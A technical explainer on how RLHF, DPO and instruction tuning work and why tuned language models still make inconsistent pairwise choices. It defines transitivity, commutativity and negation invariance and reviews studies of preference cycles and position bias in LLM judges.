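# Limits of RLHF and instruction tuning for producing logically consistent model preferences

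## How language models are tuned, and whose preferences are involved

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Its developers first train it on an enormous collection of text, which is called pretraining, and then train it further so that it answers requests rather than merely continuing them. The two kinds of further training that matter most here are supervised instruction tuning, which uses prompts paired with example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which steers the model towards answers that people, or a model of their judgments, rate highly. The result is a tuned model, the kind people use in chat windows.

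Practitioners use tuned language models for tasks such as simulating survey responses, helping with peer review and answering ethical questions (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*). Much of this work involves choosing the better of two options, and the choices are not always consistent. A model may choose A over B, B over C and then C over A, which is called a preference cycle. It may also change its choice when the same two options appear in the other order. What tuning rewards and whose preferences go into it help explain why it leaves room for these contradictions.

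### Learning from example answers

After pretraining, a language model tends to continue whatever text it receives. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a question about the capital of France, which such a model might follow with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Instruction tuning corrects this by training the model on thousands or millions of prompts paired with good answers, which makes those answers more probable.

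The training goal is the log-probability of the given answer. The model assigns a probability to each token of the answer, given the prompt and the tokens already written. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these numbers, so its logarithm is their logarithms' sum, and training minimises the negative of that sum:

loss = −log p(answer | prompt) = −(log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + …)

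Suppose an example answer has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The whole answer has a probability of 0.36, and the loss is about 1.02 (using natural logarithms). If training raises all three probabilities to 0.9, the answer's probability rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.32. Pretraining uses the same loss, as Lambert points out, but in instruction tuning developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss so that the model learns to produce answers rather than predict users' questions.

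The loss formula covers one answer to one prompt. If an example pairs the question "Which is better, A or B?" with the answer "A", training makes "A" a more probable answer to that prompt. The loss has no term for the answer when the question lists B first.

### One comparison on its way through RLHF

Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describes preference training as adding a different signal to instruction tuning, namely which answer a person likes better. People find it easier to choose between answers than to write a good one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games, where people watched pairs of video clips a second or two long and picked the behaviour they preferred. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human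 feedback*, applied it to GPT-3, and their three-step procedure is still the usual way to explain RLHF.

Suppose a prompt asks for an explanation of why the sky is blue, for a six-year-old. The instruction-tuned model writes two answers. Answer A is short and plain, while answer B is correct but uses many technical details about wavelengths. An annotator, a person who rates or compares answers to produce training data, picks A. The dataset records that A was chosen and B rejected for this prompt, but not why A won or by how much. Some projects ask annotators to rate the strength of their preference on a graded scale, but according to Lambert, even these have reduced the rating to a binary signal before training.

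Developers then fit a reward model to many such lines. This is usually a copy of the instruction-tuned model with a new final layer, which outputs a single number in place of a prediction about the next token. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, r. The Bradley–Terry model links these scores to the annotators' choices by turning the difference between two of them into a probability:

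P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model currently scores answer A at 2.0 and answer B at 1.0. The difference is 1, and 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) is 0.73, so the reward model predicts that an annotator will choose A about 73% of the time. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 3 would give 95%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

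The loss for the comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the annotator's choice. Here it is 0.31, and it would have been 1.31 if the annotator had picked B. Training raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's score, and changes them more when the formula gave the annotator's choice a lower probability. Ouyang and colleagues did this with comparisons on 33,000 prompts. Once trained, the reward model can score answers that no annotator has read.

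In the reinforcement learning step, the language model writes answers to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. There is a catch. The reward model is accurate only for answers resembling the ones it was fitted to, and a language model that chases the score without restraint can wander off into text that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

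objective = r(answer) − β × (log p(answer) under the current model − log p(answer) under the starting model)

The number β sets how heavily drift is penalized. If the current model is about 150 times as likely as the starting model to write an answer, the difference between the logarithms is about 5. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.5, which lowers a score of 2.0 to 1.5. The average of the bracketed term over the model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that the penalty also helps to keep the answers varied and stops the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring reply.

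Rafailov and colleagues' method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), doesn't need a separate reward model. The penalised objective has a known best solution, in which each answer's probability is its probability under the starting model multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the total is one. Solving for the reward r gives β times the logarithm of the ratio between the tuned and starting probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. DPO still relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which subtracts one answer's reward from the other's, so the prompt term cancels. This leaves a loss on the language model's own probabilities. Each update favours the chosen answer over the rejected one, relative to the starting model, and requires no newly generated answers.

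Tuning recipes have grown considerably since 2022. The latest version of Lambert's book, from November 2026, describes many more rounds of training, reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, and methods for merging several specialist models into one. Language models also supply many of the comparisons that people once made, although the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

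### Annotators, reward model and tuned model

In writing on RLHF, "preferences" can mean the annotators' judgments, the reward model's scores or the tuned model's choices. Much confusion about consistency comes from mixing up these three meanings.

The annotators' preferences come from particular people doing a particular job, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge about their own study. They hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The contractors followed the researchers' instructions and worked largely on prompts from OpenAI's customers. Any two contractors agreed about 73% of the time, and to save money, only one judged most of the comparisons. Each contractor ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt, and the researchers split every ranking into pairs. Majority votes pooled from several people can form a cycle even when each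 person's pairs come from a strict ranking and so contain no cycle.

A reward model reduces all this to one score per answer. If A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C, and the Bradley–Terry formula makes A more likely to win against C. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example of three answers, here called X, Y and Z, with scores of 0, log 9 and log 2. Under the formula, Y beats X with a probability of 0.90, Y beats Z with 0.82 and Z beats X with 0.67, so every pair agrees with the order Y, Z, X. No three scores could make X likely to beat Y, Y likely to beat Z and Z likely to beat X, so a reward model fitted to comparisons that contain such a cycle cannot reproduce it.

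A model trained on such scores can still make cyclic choices. Developers normally release the tuned model without the reward model, so when a user asks "Which is better, A or B?", the tuned model has no stored scores to look up. It generates a new output for each prompt.

Even if RLHF did include comparison questions and the reward model scored the replies, the guarantee against cycles would cover only rival answers to the same prompt, whereas a preference cycle runs across three prompts. The reward model may score "A" higher in reply to "A or B?", "B" higher in reply to "B or C?", and "C" higher in reply to "C or A?". Each ordering is consistent by itself, but a model that follows all three has a cycle. Rafailov and colleagues proved that adding to the reward any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best tuned model. Comparisons between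 answers to one prompt therefore do not determine how scores for different prompts relate. Ruling out the cycle would require some training signal that spans related prompts.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, found such cycles in the judgments of tuned models, as did Chawla and colleagues.

DPO makes the confusion even easier, because anyone with access to the probabilities of a DPO-tuned model and its starting model can compute an implicit reward for any answer. Those rewards are single numbers, so rankings based on them cannot cycle either. But when the model is asked which of two answers it would choose, nothing in the DPO loss forces it to pick the one with the higher implicit reward.

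*Utility Engineering* (2025) likewise warns against confusing a reward model with a language model's own values. It also argues that language models have values of their own, a stronger claim than the study of consistency requires. Here, a model preference is a pattern in what a model chooses when someone asks it to compare options. Chawla and colleagues use the word in this way, to mean that the model behaves as if it had an ordering, whatever goes on inside it.

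### Asking a model to choose

Researchers mostly measure such patterns with forced choice. The prompt in *Utility Engineering* describes two possible states of the world, labelled A and B, and instructs the model to indicate which it would prefer by responding with only "A" or "B". One option might be that the model receives a pet parrot.

A single reply is weak evidence of a preference, because models usually pick their words partly at random. If a chooser exactly followed the probabilities given by the scores for X, Y and Z, and made each of the three comparisons once, independently, its choices would form a cycle about 11% of the time, even though the underlying ranking is perfectly consistent. So researchers repeat each question and estimate how often each option wins. They also swap the order of the options, because models can favour a position. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) presented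 every pair to the model ten times in each order and combined the 20 results into one win probability. Chawla and colleagues compared every possible pair among 50 items, with questions such as which of two jokes is funnier. They took more precautions, using four wordings, both orders, random labels and repeated samples.

Pooling the two orders can make a strong habit look like indifference, because a model that always picks whichever option comes first will split its 20 votes ten to ten. Liu and colleagues detect this habit by keeping the two orders apart and checking whether the same item wins both times. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) gives each option half a vote when a reply does not parse as a choice, so a model that often refuses to choose will also appear closer to indifferent.

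A strict forced-choice test makes a model choose even between options it would otherwise have called equal or declined to compare, so some of the contradictions the test finds may come from those pairs. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave models moral dilemmas and let them answer "equal" or "depends" instead of choosing a side. It left those answers out of its rankings and reported their frequency separately. The people who compared video clips for Christiano and colleagues could also call two clips equally good or decline to compare them.

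## What it means for preferences to be logically consistent

Preferences can be inconsistent only across answers to several related questions, and finding a contradiction requires a rule about which answers fit together. Liu and colleagues use three such rules: transitivity, commutativity and negation invariance. Each rule has a score from 0% to 100%, and a judge (here, any person or model that compares options) can do well on one while failing another completely.

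### Three properties and their scores

Transitivity applies to three or more options. A judge that prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa should also prefer tea to cocoa. Commutativity applies to one pair presented in two orders. A judge that picks tea when asked "tea or coffee?" should also pick tea when asked "coffee or tea?" Negation invariance applies to one pair and two opposite questions. A judge that answers "tea" to "Which is better?" should answer "coffee" to "Which is worse?"

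Imagine a model that answers twelve questions about these drinks as follows:

| Order in the prompt | "Which is better?" | "Which is worse?" |
|---|---|---|
| tea, coffee | tea | coffee |
| coffee, tea | tea | tea |
| coffee, cocoa | coffee | cocoa |
| cocoa, coffee | cocoa | coffee |
| tea, cocoa | cocoa | tea |
| cocoa, tea | cocoa | tea |

The commutativity score is the share of pairs for which the same item wins in both orders. If a model picks tea over coffee in both orders and cocoa over tea in both orders, but picks whichever of coffee and cocoa comes first, its score is two out of three, or 67%. A model that answers "A" in both orders has picked a different item each time, so that pair counts as inconsistent.

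The negation score is the share of questions, counting both orders, for which the opposite wording produces the opposite choice. The model fails once, in the second row, where it names tea as both the better and the worse drink, so it scores five out of six, or 83%.

For transitivity, Liu and colleagues draw each item as a point and each choice as an arrow from the winner to the loser. They then pick K items at random and check whether the arrows between them ever lead back to where they started:

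transitivity score = (sampled K-item sets without a cycle) / (all sampled K-item sets)

They sample at most 1,000 sets, enough to estimate the true share to within about three percentage points. Most of their results use sets of five.

The three drinks form only one set, so the score is either 0% or 100%, depending on which of the model's two different answers about coffee and cocoa the graph uses. If it uses the answer from "coffee, cocoa", tea beats coffee, coffee beats cocoa and cocoa beats tea. This is a cycle, so the score is 0%. If it uses the answer from "cocoa, coffee", the choices form the ranking cocoa, tea, coffee, so the score is 100%.

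When every pair has a winner, any cycle of more than three options includes three that form a cycle themselves. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if A beats C, then A, C and D do. Checking every triple is therefore enough to find out whether a complete set of choices has a cycle. Larger sets are still useful because they spread models' scores further apart. A set of five contains ten triples, and it fails if any one of them is cyclic. Larger sets also matter when some comparisons are missing, since a cycle of four can then exist without any cycle of three.

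### What guessing would score

K items form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair has two possible results, so there are 2 to the power K(K − 1)/2 possible sets of choices. Only K! of them (K × (K − 1) × … × 1) are rankings. A judge that tosses a coin for every pair therefore avoids a cycle with this probability:

P(no cycle) = K! / 2^(K(K − 1)/2)

For three items this is 6/8, or 75%. The text of Liu and colleagues' paper gives the number of possible sets of choices for K items as 2^K. This is correct for three items but must be a misprint, because five items have 120 rankings and the formula would allow only 32 sets of choices.

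A judge with a real ranking that sometimes slips is more realistic than a coin. Suppose the true ranking is A, B, C, and each of the three choices goes against it with probability p, independently of the others. Two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. In one, the judge gets A against B and B against C right but picks C over A, which has a probability of p(1 − p)². In the other, the judge gets both of those pairs wrong and A against C right, which has a probability of p²(1 − p). Together they give:

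P(cycle) = p(1 − p)² + p²(1 − p) = p(1 − p)

With 10% errors, 9% of triples are cyclic. But 27% of triples contain at least one error, so two-thirds of the triples with something wrong in them look perfectly transitive. The same calculation for larger sets gives the last column here:

| Items in the set | Possible sets of choices | Rankings | No cycle, coin tosses | No cycle, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
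| 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% | 91% |
| 4 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% | 75% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% | 55% |

A transitivity score of 75% is no better than random guessing for sets of three, but well above it for sets of five. Random guessing scores 50% on both commutativity and negation invariance.

The rate of cycles expected by chance also depends on which triples are counted. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences between long answers, classes a triple as untestable if B beats both A and C, because no preference between A and C could then complete a cycle. Leaving out these triples removes two of the eight equally likely outcomes, neither of them a cycle, so the rate expected from coin tosses rises from 25% to 33%. The models tested there had rates between 4.7% and 15.3%, below both chance levels.

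Where an error falls matters as much as how often errors happen. In a ranking of ten items, reversing one pairwise choice so that the sixth item beats the fifth produces another valid ranking. If the reversed choice instead has the tenth item beating the first, each of the eight items between them completes a cycle, and 22% of all five-item sets contain a cycle. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) proposes a measure that is less sensitive to the error's position, the smallest number of choices that would have to change for the judgments to form a valid ranking, with ties allowed. In the second example, that number is one.

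*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) uses another measure, Kendall and Smith's coefficient of consistency, which divides the number of cyclic triples by the largest number possible and subtracts the result from one. For large collections of items, this is close to 1 − 4r, where r is the share of triples that are cyclic. Choosing by coin toss makes 25% of triples cyclic and scores about zero, while a judge with 9% cyclic triples scores about 0.64.

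### Why one property is not enough

Suppose a researcher numbers the items and asks about each pair once, always listing the lower number first. A judge that always picks the first option will prefer the lower-numbered item in every pair. These preferences can't form a cycle, so the judge gets a perfect transitivity score even though its choices don't depend on the items' content.

The graph-building procedure in Liu and colleagues' appendix goes through the pairs in a fixed order, puts the earlier item first in the prompt and draws one arrow for each pair. Elsewhere in the appendix, they say they collected answers for both orders and both wordings, but the graph-building procedure has no step that combines the two orders.

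Their results also imply that each pair contributed only one arrow. When Mistral-7B judged summaries, 95% of its five-item sets had no cycle, although it kept the same choice on only 60% of pairs when their order was swapped. If both orders had contributed arrows, every pair that flipped would have formed a two-item cycle, and at most about 60% of the sets could have been free of cycles. So when a model has high transitivity and low commutativity, part of the transitivity may come from favouring one position.

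Listing each pair in a random order, as Pokharel and colleagues do, closes this loophole. The first-option judge's choices then amount to coin tosses, and its score on sets of five drops from 100% to about 12%. Randomising doesn't make the other two tests unnecessary, though. These are the scores that five simple judges would get on three items, with each pair entering the graph once in a fixed order:

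| Judge | Transitivity | Commutativity | Negation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first option | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Picks the first option for "better" and the second for "worse" | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Follows a ranking, but reads "worse" as "better" | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Follows the rules of rock, paper, scissors | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Tosses a coin (average score) | 75% | 50% | 50% |

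### Ties

Liu and colleagues prompt the model to answer only "A" or "B" when comparing summaries and documents. Other tests allow ties, which create new ways to be inconsistent. *TrustJudge* (2025) counts a set of answers as inconsistent if it contains a cycle, or if A ties with B and B ties with C but A and C do not tie.

It is debatable whether that last pattern is a fault. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six language models compare school texts for readability and student essays for quality. They asked about every pair in both orders and treated a flipped verdict as a tie. With this method, no model produced a measurable share of pure cycles. The pattern with two ties and one clear preference made up 4% to 29% of triples, depending on the model and the texts.

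Brocai and Becker argue that such answers can be reasonable, because differences too small to notice can add up. Someone may not be able to tell water at 30 degrees from water at 31, or 31 from 32, but still feel the difference between 30 and 32.

### The axioms of expected utility

Transitivity is also one of four axioms in expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice between gambles. The expected utility of a gamble is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all the outcomes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains, von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if some assignment of values makes the preferred gamble always the one with the higher expected utility. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, illustrate the axioms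 with snacks, and most of these examples follow theirs:

- Completeness: for any two options, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent. Liking an apple and a banana equally satisfies this, but having no view at all on how they compare does not.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Someone who likes apples at least as much as bananas, and bananas at least as much as chocolate, must like apples at least as much as chocolate.
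- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. For the same person, there must be some odds at which a gamble between an apple and chocolate is worth exactly one banana.
- Independence: adding the same chance of a third outcome to two options does not change which is better. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.

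People often resist continuity and independence. Many think they wouldn't risk death for $10 at any odds, which would violate continuity, but they would accept a small risk of death by crossing a street to pick up a $10 bill. The classic problem for independence is the Allais paradox. In one version, people choose between $2,400 for certain and a draw from 100 tickets, of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many take the certain money. But if the 66 tickets are changed to pay nothing under either option, many of the same people prefer 33 chances in 100 of winning $2,500 to 34 chances in 100 of winning $2,400. Under independence, this change should not affect their preference, because in each choice the 66 tickets pay the same under both options.

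Completeness and transitivity are enough to rank a finite set of options and give each a number that reflects its rank. Continuity and independence make the distances between the numbers meaningful. Suppose someone ranks a holiday in Cardiff above one in Bangkok, and Bangkok above Amsterdam. If they are indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a 75% chance of Cardiff and a 25% chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's number is three-quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

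Forced-choice tests of language models check only some of the four axioms. A model that has to answer "A" or "B" cannot fail completeness, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the axiom holds automatically if preferences are just choices and the chooser has to choose. Continuity and independence apply only when some of the options are gambles. None of the four axioms covers the order or wording of a question, because they describe preferences that the chooser already has. Researchers see only a language model's replies to prompts, and they can use commutativity and negation invariance to test whether replies to different prompts about the same pair of options show the same preference.

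Related requirements apply to purchases under a budget and to betting odds, and the usual defence of transitivity is that a trader could drain money from anyone whose preferences run in a circle. A model can know any of these requirements without obeying it. *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) turned principles of economic rationality, including transitivity, into multiple-choice questions with one correct answer, and a model could answer all of them correctly yet still make cyclic choices. Its "independence" questions test whether a preference for A over B survives when a third option, C, becomes available, which is different from the independence axiom above.

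### Consistency, accuracy, agreement and repeatability

The three consistency scores compare a model's answers only with one another. They can therefore be computed without correct answers or annotators, but a judge can score well on them and still be bad. A judge that always prefers the longer of two texts gets perfect scores on all three properties as long as no two texts are equally long. So does a judge that gets every comparison wrong, which is why the formula p(1 − p) gives no cycles when p is 1. Pokharel and colleagues, who tested models on ranking homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment, acknowledge that their measures would not detect a judge with a perfectly consistent bias.

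Inconsistency limits accuracy. If a question has a correct answer, such as which of two events happened later, a model that changes its choice when the options are swapped must be wrong in one of the two orders. A model that keeps its choice on 60% of pairs therefore gets half of its answers right on the other 40%, so its overall accuracy can range from 20%, if all its stable choices are wrong, to 80%, if they are all right.

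Liu and colleagues measure agreement with people separately from consistency, as the share of a model's choices that match the annotators' labels. Agreement also differs from accuracy. Brocai and Becker point out, for example, that teachers' ratings of a text's readability may differ from how well students understand it.

Liu and colleagues reworded a prompt in ten ways and found that wordings with higher commutativity generally also produced more agreement with people. Brocai and Becker found a much looser connection. Gemma-3-4B kept only 22% of its verdicts on the school texts after a swap, while GPT-5.4-nano kept 78%. Yet the two models' rankings correlated almost equally well with the teachers' ranking, at 0.68 and 0.69.

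The two results are compatible because Liu and colleagues score individual choices, while Brocai and Becker score a whole ranking built from comparisons in both orders. When a verdict flips with the order, one of the two answers is wrong, which lowers agreement on individual choices, but the two answers cancel out in the ranking. Most flips also involve texts of similar quality, where a mistake has little effect on the ranking. Across Brocai and Becker's twelve combinations of model and text collection, the correlation between consistency and ranking accuracy was 0.90 when consistency was measured on the quarter of pairs furthest apart in quality. It was 0.56 when measured on all pairs, which was not statistically significant with so few data points.

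Finally, a model can be repeatable without being consistent. Liu and colleagues measure repeatability by sampling ten answers to the same question and recording the share that agree with the majority. (Coin tosses would average about 62%, since one side usually comes out ahead.) They found that models with higher transitivity also tended to repeat themselves more. But a model can have either property without the other, as Pokharel and colleagues show with two imaginary judges. One picks a new random ranking for each run and answers every question in line with it, so its answers never form a cycle within a run but can change between runs. The other gives the same cyclic answers every time.

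Real models can differ in a similar way. Pokharel and colleagues compared three small open models on four sets of households and patients. They measured stability by how closely the rankings from two separate samples of comparisons matched. Llama-3-8B had the fewest cyclic triples on all four sets. Qwen2.5-7B had the most stable rankings on all four, but also the most cyclic triples on three of them. This stability partly reflects how much data goes into each ranking. In their simulations, two runs with a consistency coefficient of 0.5 produced rankings that correlated at about 0.55 for 20 items and 0.79 for 100, because each item took part in more comparisons when there were 100.

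## How often tuned models contradict themselves

### Summaries, documents and events

Liu and colleagues measured transitivity, commutativity and negation invariance in ten tuned models from 2023 and 2024. Eight were small open models, such as Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and the other two were GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V2. Each model did three tasks: choosing the more coherent of two summaries, the document that better matched a search query, and the earlier of two events in a story. These are some of the scores on summaries, along with what random guessing would get:

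| Model | Transitivity (sets of five) | Commutativity | Negation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium | 96.2% | 71.0% | 78.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 95.1% | 59.9% | 51.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.8% | 78.1% | 78.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 91.0% | 76.1% | 48.9% |
| Llama-2-13B | 86.6% | 59.3% | 84.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.5% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Random guessing | 11.7% | 50% | 50% |

Cycles were fairly rare. Even GPT-3.5, which had the lowest transitivity score of the ten models, produced a cycle in only about one set in six. The models did much worse on the other two properties. Mistral-7B, for example, had the second-highest transitivity score but did not do much better than guessing on these.

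A good score on one property is a poor guide to the others. Across the ten models, transitivity on summaries correlates at 0.43 with commutativity and 0.02 with negation invariance, but with so few models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. Some scores were worse than guessing. Phi-3-mini scored only 39% on negation invariance for documents, which means that it usually named the same document when asked opposite questions.

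Averages over the ten models show how the task matters, and what happened when the researchers asked for written reasoning before the answer:

| Task | Transitivity | Transitivity with reasoning | Commutativity | Commutativity with reasoning | Negation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 91% | 64% | 66% | 64% | 71% |
| Documents | 87% | 72% | 70% | 74% | 78% |
| Events | 93% | 70% | 78% | 73% | 72% |

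Liu and colleagues suggest that models were more consistent on events because the order of two events is more objective than the quality of two summaries. The averages support this for transitivity and commutativity, but not for negation invariance, which was highest on documents.

Written reasoning lowered transitivity in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and task and left it unchanged in the other. Llama-2-7B's transitivity on summaries fell from 88% to 43%. Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning may introduce a different standard into each comparison. For example, a model might judge one pair of summaries by how well the sentences connect and the next by how much they cover.

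Another possible cause is that reasoning weakens the models' habit of favouring one position, a habit that can hide cycles. On documents, average commutativity rose as transitivity fell. But on summaries and events both fell, so this can't be the whole explanation. All ten models predate models trained to write long chains of reasoning, and the result may not apply to those.

### Cycles among LLM judges

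Developers often rank chat models by having another language model, called an LLM judge, compare their answers. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) studied AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks models by how often they win against the same baseline model. Using one baseline saves a lot of comparisons, but it assumes that a model that does better against the baseline would also win a direct comparison.

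Xu and colleagues took answers from three models at a time and had GPT-4-Turbo or GPT-3.5-Turbo compare each pair. They presented the answers in both orders, twice each, and averaged the probabilities. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 4% of instructions when the three models clearly differed in quality, and on 8.5% when all three were close in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was between 21% and 23% whichever models it compared, close to the 25% expected from coin tosses.

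Much of this came from position bias. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, swapping the order of the answers changed the winner of at least one of the three pairs on more than 96% of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo was much more consistent, and its cycles were concentrated on the instructions where order did affect a verdict. But it also produced some cycles where all three verdicts stayed the same after the swap. Xu and colleagues compare these cycles to rock, paper, scissors, and think they arise from the judge's hidden criteria when answers are similar in quality.

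Averaging the results from the two orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's cycles by 17% to 44%, compared with choosing an order at random. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, averaging slightly increased cycles. Its position bias was so strong that the two results often averaged to a probability near 50%, where a tiny difference decides the winner. Adding a checklist of criteria to the prompt made cycles slightly rarer, while allowing ties increased both cycles and position bias. Asking for written reasoning reduced position bias but increased cycles. Liu and colleagues' averages for documents follow the same pattern.

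To find out how much the baseline matters, Xu and colleagues used each of 20 models as the baseline in turn, producing 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models had the same position in every ranking, and two rankings agreed on 61% of positions on average. After averaging over all instructions, they found no cycles between models, but the sizes of the win rates were inconsistent. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. Under the Bradley–Terry model, GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. Small mismatches like this can reorder models with similar scores, but sampling error can too, so some of the reordering would probably happen even with a transitive judge.

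Their remedy was to compare every model with every other and fit Bradley–Terry scores to the results. This raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, from 0.950 to 0.964. But it takes 190 pairings to rank 20 models this way, compared with 19 using a fixed baseline. Xu and colleagues therefore designed a tournament that adds a new model to a list of 20 with five pairings, by matching it with models close to its current estimated strength. The tournament's rankings were almost as good as those from the full comparison.

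The verdicts of models trained specifically to compare answers can also depend on the order of the answers. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested RRM-7B, which, unlike a standard reward model, reads two answers together. Its accuracy on a test of instruction following was 75.8% in one order and 29.6% in another, so order alone must have changed its verdict on at least 46% of the pairs. The paper's own judge, whose training included randomly ordered answers, was much more stable.

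### Sorting with an inconsistent judge

Sorting algorithms save comparisons by assuming transitivity. Merge sort, for example, divides a list into parts, sorts each part, and merges them by repeatedly comparing the top remaining item of each. Suppose a model prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea. If the algorithm first sorts tea and coffee, it then compares tea with cocoa. Cocoa wins, so the final ranking is cocoa, tea, coffee, and the algorithm never compares coffee with cocoa. If it starts with coffee and cocoa instead, the same preferences produce the ranking tea, coffee, cocoa.

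Liu and colleagues tested five models as the judge in PairS, a ranking method based on merge sort. They measured how closely the resulting rankings of summaries correlated with human ratings, first with one order per comparison and then with the average of both orders:

| Model | Agreement with people on single pairs | Transitivity | Ranking correlation, one order | Ranking correlation, both orders |
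|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63.6% | 95.1% | 0.277 | 0.312 |
| Phi-3-mini | 65.6% | 92.8% | 0.339 | 0.380 |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.3% | 82.5% | 0.335 | 0.363 |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.8% | 91.0% | 0.377 | 0.389 |
| Phi-3-medium | 68.8% | 96.2% | 0.389 | 0.413 |

The quality of the models' rankings follows their agreement with people much more closely than their transitivity. Mistral-7B, for example, had the second-highest transitivity but produced the worst rankings. Liu and colleagues conclude that more transitive models rank better, and point out that Phi-3-mini beat GPT-3.5 despite agreeing slightly less with people, but the difference with one order was only 0.004.

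The paper's other conclusion, that less commutative models gain more from averaging both orders, has better support. Llama-3-8B, the most commutative of the five, gained 0.012, while Mistral-7B gained 0.035 and Phi-3-mini 0.041. However, the paper gives Phi-3-mini's commutativity on summaries as 46.9% beside the sorting results but as 66.9% in the main results. If 46.9% is correct, ranking the five models by gain exactly reverses their ranking by commutativity, but at 66.9%, Phi-3-mini gained more than Mistral-7B despite being more commutative.

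### Moral choices, investments, films and taxes

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested five newer models on a wider range of choices, asking which of two situations was morally worse. Each situation violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical well-being. The 21 pairs of principles made up one set of choices, and each model faced 12 sets, covering six levels of severity with each pair in both orders. The researchers read each model's probabilities for the two answers directly, so they didn't need to repeat questions.

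In 36 of the 60 sets, the more probable choices formed a ranking without cycles. Coin tosses would produce such a ranking of seven items only 0.24% of the time. GPT-5.2 did best, with a ranking in 10 of its 12 sets. But the preferences were often weak. Only eight sets, six of them from GPT-5.2, had a ranking in which every choice was at least 90% probable.

The rankings also depended heavily on the order of the options. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented a ranking, in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, Grok 4.1 Fast went from ranking physical harm as the worst violation to ranking it as the second least serious, and almost all of its ranking reversed. A strong bias toward one position would have this effect if the pairs followed a fixed order.

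When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, most of these problems seemed to disappear. Four of the five models had a complete ranking, always with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least serious. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the model's rankings from individual sets. Averaging over severity is harder to justify than averaging over the two orders, because it combines situations in which a model could have good reasons to rank the principles differently.

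Models chose more consistently when the options differed only in two numbers. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investment portfolios described by their expected return and risk. The researchers averaged results over both orders of the options and scored transitivity on triples where the first two choices formed a chain, such as A over B and B over C. Random choices would score 0.5. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest score, 0.857, and four models had a perfect 1. Every model also consistently favoured a portfolio with both a higher return and lower risk than the alternative.

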